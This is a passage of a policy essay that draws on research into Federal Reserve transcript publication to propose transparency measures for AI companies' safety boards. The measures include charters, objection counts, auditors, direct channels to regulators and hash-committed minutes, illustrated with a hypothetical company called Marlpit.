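The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, meets in private about eight times a year. It announces each decision straight away but releases the full transcript only after five years. It adopted both practices in the 1990s under Alan Greenspan, and published the transcripts under pressure from Congress (Rugaber, 2026, *Warsh's gamble*).

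The way the transcripts came to light created a natural experiment. Researchers can compare what members said when they thought their words were private with what they said once they expected publication. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 most members learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later agreed to publish all future ones. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

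Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, looked for signs of this in meetings from 1989 to 1997. After 1993, members were less likely to disagree aloud with the interest rate Greenspan proposed. Their voting, which had been public all along, did not change. That makes it more likely that publication, rather than a change in the economy, made members more cautious in discussion.

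*Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (Gardner and Woolley, 2017) questions whether publishing transcripts discouraged dissent. It notes that disagreement with Greenspan was already low and fell only slightly, and that more moderate members had joined. Gardner and Woolley also searched every transcript from 1978 to 2007 for words and phrases associated with reasoning. The share of sentences containing them rose from 14.3 per cent before publication to 18.6 per cent afterwards, but the rise had begun when Greenspan became chair in 1987. After allowing for the chair and other factors, they found that publication had no significant effect on that share. Publication could still have discouraged dissent, since a member can give plenty of reasons while holding back the most awkward objection.

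*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) found both losses and gains from transparency. The next table shows how the average member's contribution to the policy debate changed after 1993.

| Measure | Change after 1993 |
|---|---|
| Questions asked | 29% fewer |
| Separate statements | 16% fewer |
| Words spoken | 30% more |
| Numbers cited | 45% more |

The debate had become more like a series of prepared speeches. Editing may explain part of the change, because the Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly and may have removed brief interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers with members who had spent longer at the Fed, on the theory that newcomers had more need to build a reputation. Newcomers changed more. In the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, they cited more figures and raised a wider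 range of topics. In the policy debate that followed, they asked fewer questions and were less likely to dissent from Greenspan.

Newcomers also became more influential, in the sense that their colleagues, including Greenspan, were more likely to later discuss topics the newcomers had raised. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. But their measure of influence tracks topics, so it can't show whether the advice was good.

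*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) estimates how often each member recommended the right policy, using 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008 and a statistical model of how members form their views. Publication reduced disagreement but improved recommendations on average, mainly because members suppressed their personal leanings to look competent and unbiased. Recommendations improved in recessions but got worse in booms.

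That average gives equal weight to both kinds of mistake, which would be wrong for an AI safety committee because approving a dangerous model could kill people, while delaying a safe one costs money. Publication could improve members' judgement on average and still do harm if it made them more reluctant to object alone.

Publication can also move the real debate out of the meeting. In *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, Swank, Swank and Visser (2006) modelled a committee of experts who hide their disagreements because they want to look competent. When the committee has to publish transcripts, its members settle matters informally beforehand and then present a united front. If only some of them attend the earlier meeting, the decision draws on fewer opinions and is typically worse than under full secrecy. The Fed's records are broadly consistent with this, though informal meetings leave no transcript.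 Laurence Meyer, a former Fed governor, recalled that the chair, Alan Greenspan, used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. But private visits don't seem to explain what Hansen and colleagues found, since their results were stronger among the presidents of the regional banks, who mostly worked far from Greenspan's office.

On balance, the Fed studies support publishing decisions at once and debates later, but they don't settle how much later. The Bank of England chose eight years, while *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency* (Koroes, 2026) reports a call for the Fed to release its transcripts sooner. Five years would be too long for an AI company, whose models go out of date within months. Much of the conformity seems to come from members' concern for their own reputations, so a company could publish sooner if it left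 out who said what. The Fed has done something similar since 1936 by publishing short accounts of its meetings without attributing remarks.

Openness can also be temporary. In a report for the Bank of England, Kevin Warsh called transparency "an essential best practice for central banks". As the Fed's new chair in 2026, he sharply cut the statement it issues after each meeting. An AI company's next chief executive could likewise cut any disclosure that the company makes only out of habit.

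### A charter and some numbers

A published charter shows what the company has promised, and a named chair gives outsiders someone to question, whose reputation will suffer if the promise is false. Neither proves that the body follows the charter. A company could meet this requirement in name only by writing that the body "may" review "significant" models and appointing a distinguished chair who attends twice a year.

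Small differences in a board's voting rules can change whether a model is released. If a board of five needs three members present (its quorum) and decides by a majority of those present, two people can approve a release. A stricter charter would require three votes in favour however many members attended. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high quorum can bias a board towards inaction, but the effect of inaction depends on the default. When a meeting fails to reach its quorum, the model is released if releases go ahead unless the board objects, but held back if they need the board's approval.

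A company could also publish yearly counts of the cases its safety body considered, the objections it made and the times management overruled it. Outsiders can compare the number of cases with the number of public releases. If the company released nine models and the body considered seven cases, each covering one model, at least two releases escaped review. But outsiders can't check the count for models that the company uses only internally, and they can't tell from a number whether an objection was important.

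A body could pad its total with trivial objections, so the company should report separately how many delayed or changed a release. The company should also count objections that members raised in discussion but didn't press to a vote. Iaryczower and colleagues found that at the Fed, 22 per cent of the recommendations members voiced differed from the final decision, but only 7 per cent of formal votes were dissents. A company that published only its board's votes could likewise leave out most of the disagreement.

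### Checks by people who can see more

If a company won't publish the members' names, it can give them to a regulator or an auditor, who can confirm that the members are real, interview them and look for financial ties. In Bangladesh, such interviews exposed a workers' committee that managers had made up. The public still can't spot a conflict of interest that the regulator or auditor misses, such as a member's old friendship with the founder. The arrangement is useless if nobody contacts the members, so the regulator or auditor should announce each year how many they interviewed.

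An auditor could also attest that the body met, had a quorum and followed its conflict-of-interest rules. This would not show whether members understood what they were approving, and a body that only held ten-minute meetings could still pass. To make cursory review harder to hide, the auditor could also report the total hours of meetings and how many days in advance members received their papers. The statement would be more credible if someone other than the company chose the auditor and a second reviewer repeated some of the checks.

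A company could report its safety body's decisions confidentially to a public authority. There is a precedent in California's SB 53, which requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Reporting decisions this way would make it risky for the company to change its account later, because the report would prove what it had told officials at the time. But the report wouldn't show whether the officials understood it or acted on it.

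A company could bury an objection on page 300, where an understaffed office might never find it. Gujarat's regulator reviewed most pollution audits only as a formality. A one-page summary, signed by the chair and beginning with the objections, would be much harder to overlook.

### Letting members go over the company's head

Members know more than any auditor about whether their work makes a difference. If they can contact the authority directly, without telling the company, their silence becomes mild evidence that nothing is badly wrong. If each of five members had a 30 per cent chance of reporting a serious abuse, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would report it would be 83 per cent. But an executive who wanted a quiet board could pick five loyal friends, and the chance might then be close to zero. The channel would also be useless if members had signed agreements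 that let the company punish them for using it.

A safety body member whose name is confidential can't easily protest by resigning in public, as members of Axon's and Google's boards could. The company could instead promise to announce every departure within a few days, along with any reasons the member gave. The authority, not the company, should decide which details are too dangerous to publish.

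American listed companies have a similar duty towards investors. When a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company is run, the company must disclose this within four business days and file any letter the director wrote about it. That rule applies to directors, so it wouldn't cover a separate safety panel. A published resignation shows that somebody left and what reasons they gave, but not whether they were right. A company could also avoid having a resignation to publish by persuading an unhappy member to wait quietly until their term ended.

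### Releasing the minutes later

Publishing minutes after a delay lets outsiders compare a safety body's reasons with what happened afterwards. The minutes leave out anything members settled before the meeting, and a company could make them useless by recording only that "the board discussed the model and approved it". A charter can prevent minutes this empty by requiring them to list the documents members received, each objection, and the answer to it.

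Members are the best people to catch errors in the minutes, if they see them while they still remember the meeting. Meta's Oversight Board circulates minutes to its members within a week. It doesn't publish them, according to Schuett and colleagues, but it has sometimes let reporters into its meetings.

A long delay also gives the company time to rewrite the minutes. Suppose a board warns in March that a model might attack other companies' systems, and in June the model does. The company would be tempted to tone down the warning before anyone else read it. A cryptographic commitment makes such a change detectable.

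The method uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. One common function, SHA-256, gives a result that people usually write as 64 characters, whether the file is a sentence or a book. Changing a single comma produces a completely different result. No publicly known method can practicably work back from a SHA-256 result to an unknown file, or find two files with the same result. The company would proceed as follows:

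1. The members approve the minutes of a meeting.
2. The company generates a long random string and adds it to the end of the file.
3. It computes the hash of the whole file and publishes the hash, with the date and the number of the meeting, somewhere it can't edit later, such as a newspaper or a regulator's register.
4. It keeps the minutes and the random string confidential.
5. When the delay is over, it reveals both. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with the published one.

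If the two match, nobody has altered the minutes since the company published the hash. The random string stops people from guessing the contents early. Without it, an outsider who suspected that the minutes consisted of "The board approved Model 7" could hash that sentence and compare the result with the published hash.

A match doesn't prove that the minutes were true or complete, because a company can hash a false record. It could also write two versions, one in which the board approved the model and one in which it objected, publish a hash of each, and later reveal whichever suited it. The company should therefore publish exactly one hash per meeting, and an auditor should check the list of hashes against the members' calendars. The auditor should also hold a copy of the minutes and the random string, in case the company claims to have lost them. Members can guard against a false version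 by checking that the minutes they approved produce the published hash.

Redaction needs an extra step, because removing a dangerous paragraph changes the hash of the file. The company can hash each paragraph separately, together with a random string unique to that paragraph, and publish a single hash of the list of hashes. Later it reveals most of the paragraphs, but only the hashes of those it is withholding. Outsiders can then confirm that the revealed paragraphs are unchanged and count how many were withheld.

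The same method works for other documents. If a company publishes a hash of its release plan before the safety body reviews a model, it can later prove what it had planned before receiving the advice. A cautious company would use two hash functions, in case somebody finds a weakness in one.

### A minimum package for an invented company

Marlpit is a hypothetical frontier developer with a five-person safety board. It keeps the members' names secret because one of them has received threats. On its website, the company says only that "an independent board reviews our models". The package below would let Marlpit keep secret four of the names, its dangerous test results and the record of who said what. The last column shows which of the six properties of a working body each item supports.

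| What Marlpit does | What stays secret | Properties it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a charter and names the chair. The charter lists the events that require a review, the board's powers, its right to commission outside tests, and the rules on voting and removal | The other four names | Automatic triggers, independent information, authority to stop a release, members who can afford to dissent |
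| Publishes yearly counts of cases, objections, delays and overrulings, and sends the authority its full reasons for each overruling | The technical reasons | Authority to stop a release, consequences for ignoring the board |
| Gives the members' names and financial interests to the authority, which interviews them | The names, from the public | Members who can afford to dissent |
| Publishes an auditor's yearly statement on meetings, hours, quorum, papers and conflicts | What members discussed | Automatic triggers, independent information, staff and time |
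| Publishes a hash of each meeting's minutes, and the minutes themselves after two years, without names | Dangerous paragraphs | Independent information, because the minutes list where the board's evidence came from |
| Lets members contact the authority directly, and publishes every departure | What members tell the authority | Members who can afford to dissent, consequences for ignoring the board |

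Suppose in the first year Marlpit releases eight models to the public and starts using three others internally. It reports that the board considered eleven cases and objected to three. Management accepted two of the objections, one of which delayed a release by five weeks, and overruled the third. Outsiders can match eight of the cases to public releases, and the auditor finds the other three in the company's records. Marlpit also reveals its original release plan, which matches a hash it published before the review and shows that the delayed model was due five weeks earlier. The auditor reports nine meetings totalling 31 hours, or nearly three hours per case. A tenth meeting had no quorum, and the release it was due to consider had to wait.

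This is fairly good evidence that the board meets, hears the cases it should, and has delayed something the company wanted to release. To fake it, Marlpit would need false internal records, a careless or dishonest auditor, and five board members willing to mislead a public authority in interviews. A company could manage all of that, but many people would have to keep quiet.

The overruled objection is harder to judge. Marlpit might explain publicly that the board wanted more tests and management thought the existing ones were enough. An outsider can't tell from this who was right. The authority can, if it has competent staff, because it receives the full reasons and can ask the members for their side. If no such authority exists, Marlpit could give this role to an independent body, but that body would have no legal power to demand an answer.

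Some of the six items matter more than others. Without the charter, nobody could tell which cases the board should have heard, so the counts and the auditor's statement would mean much less. Without the auditor, outsiders would have to take most of the figures on trust. Without the direct channel, members who knew the figures were false would have no safe way to report it. Losing the hashes would matter least, since they help only if somebody later disputes the minutes. Marlpit would need months to find an auditor and agree terms with an authority, but it could publish its charter immediately, because none of the five reasons for secrecy applies to the charter.
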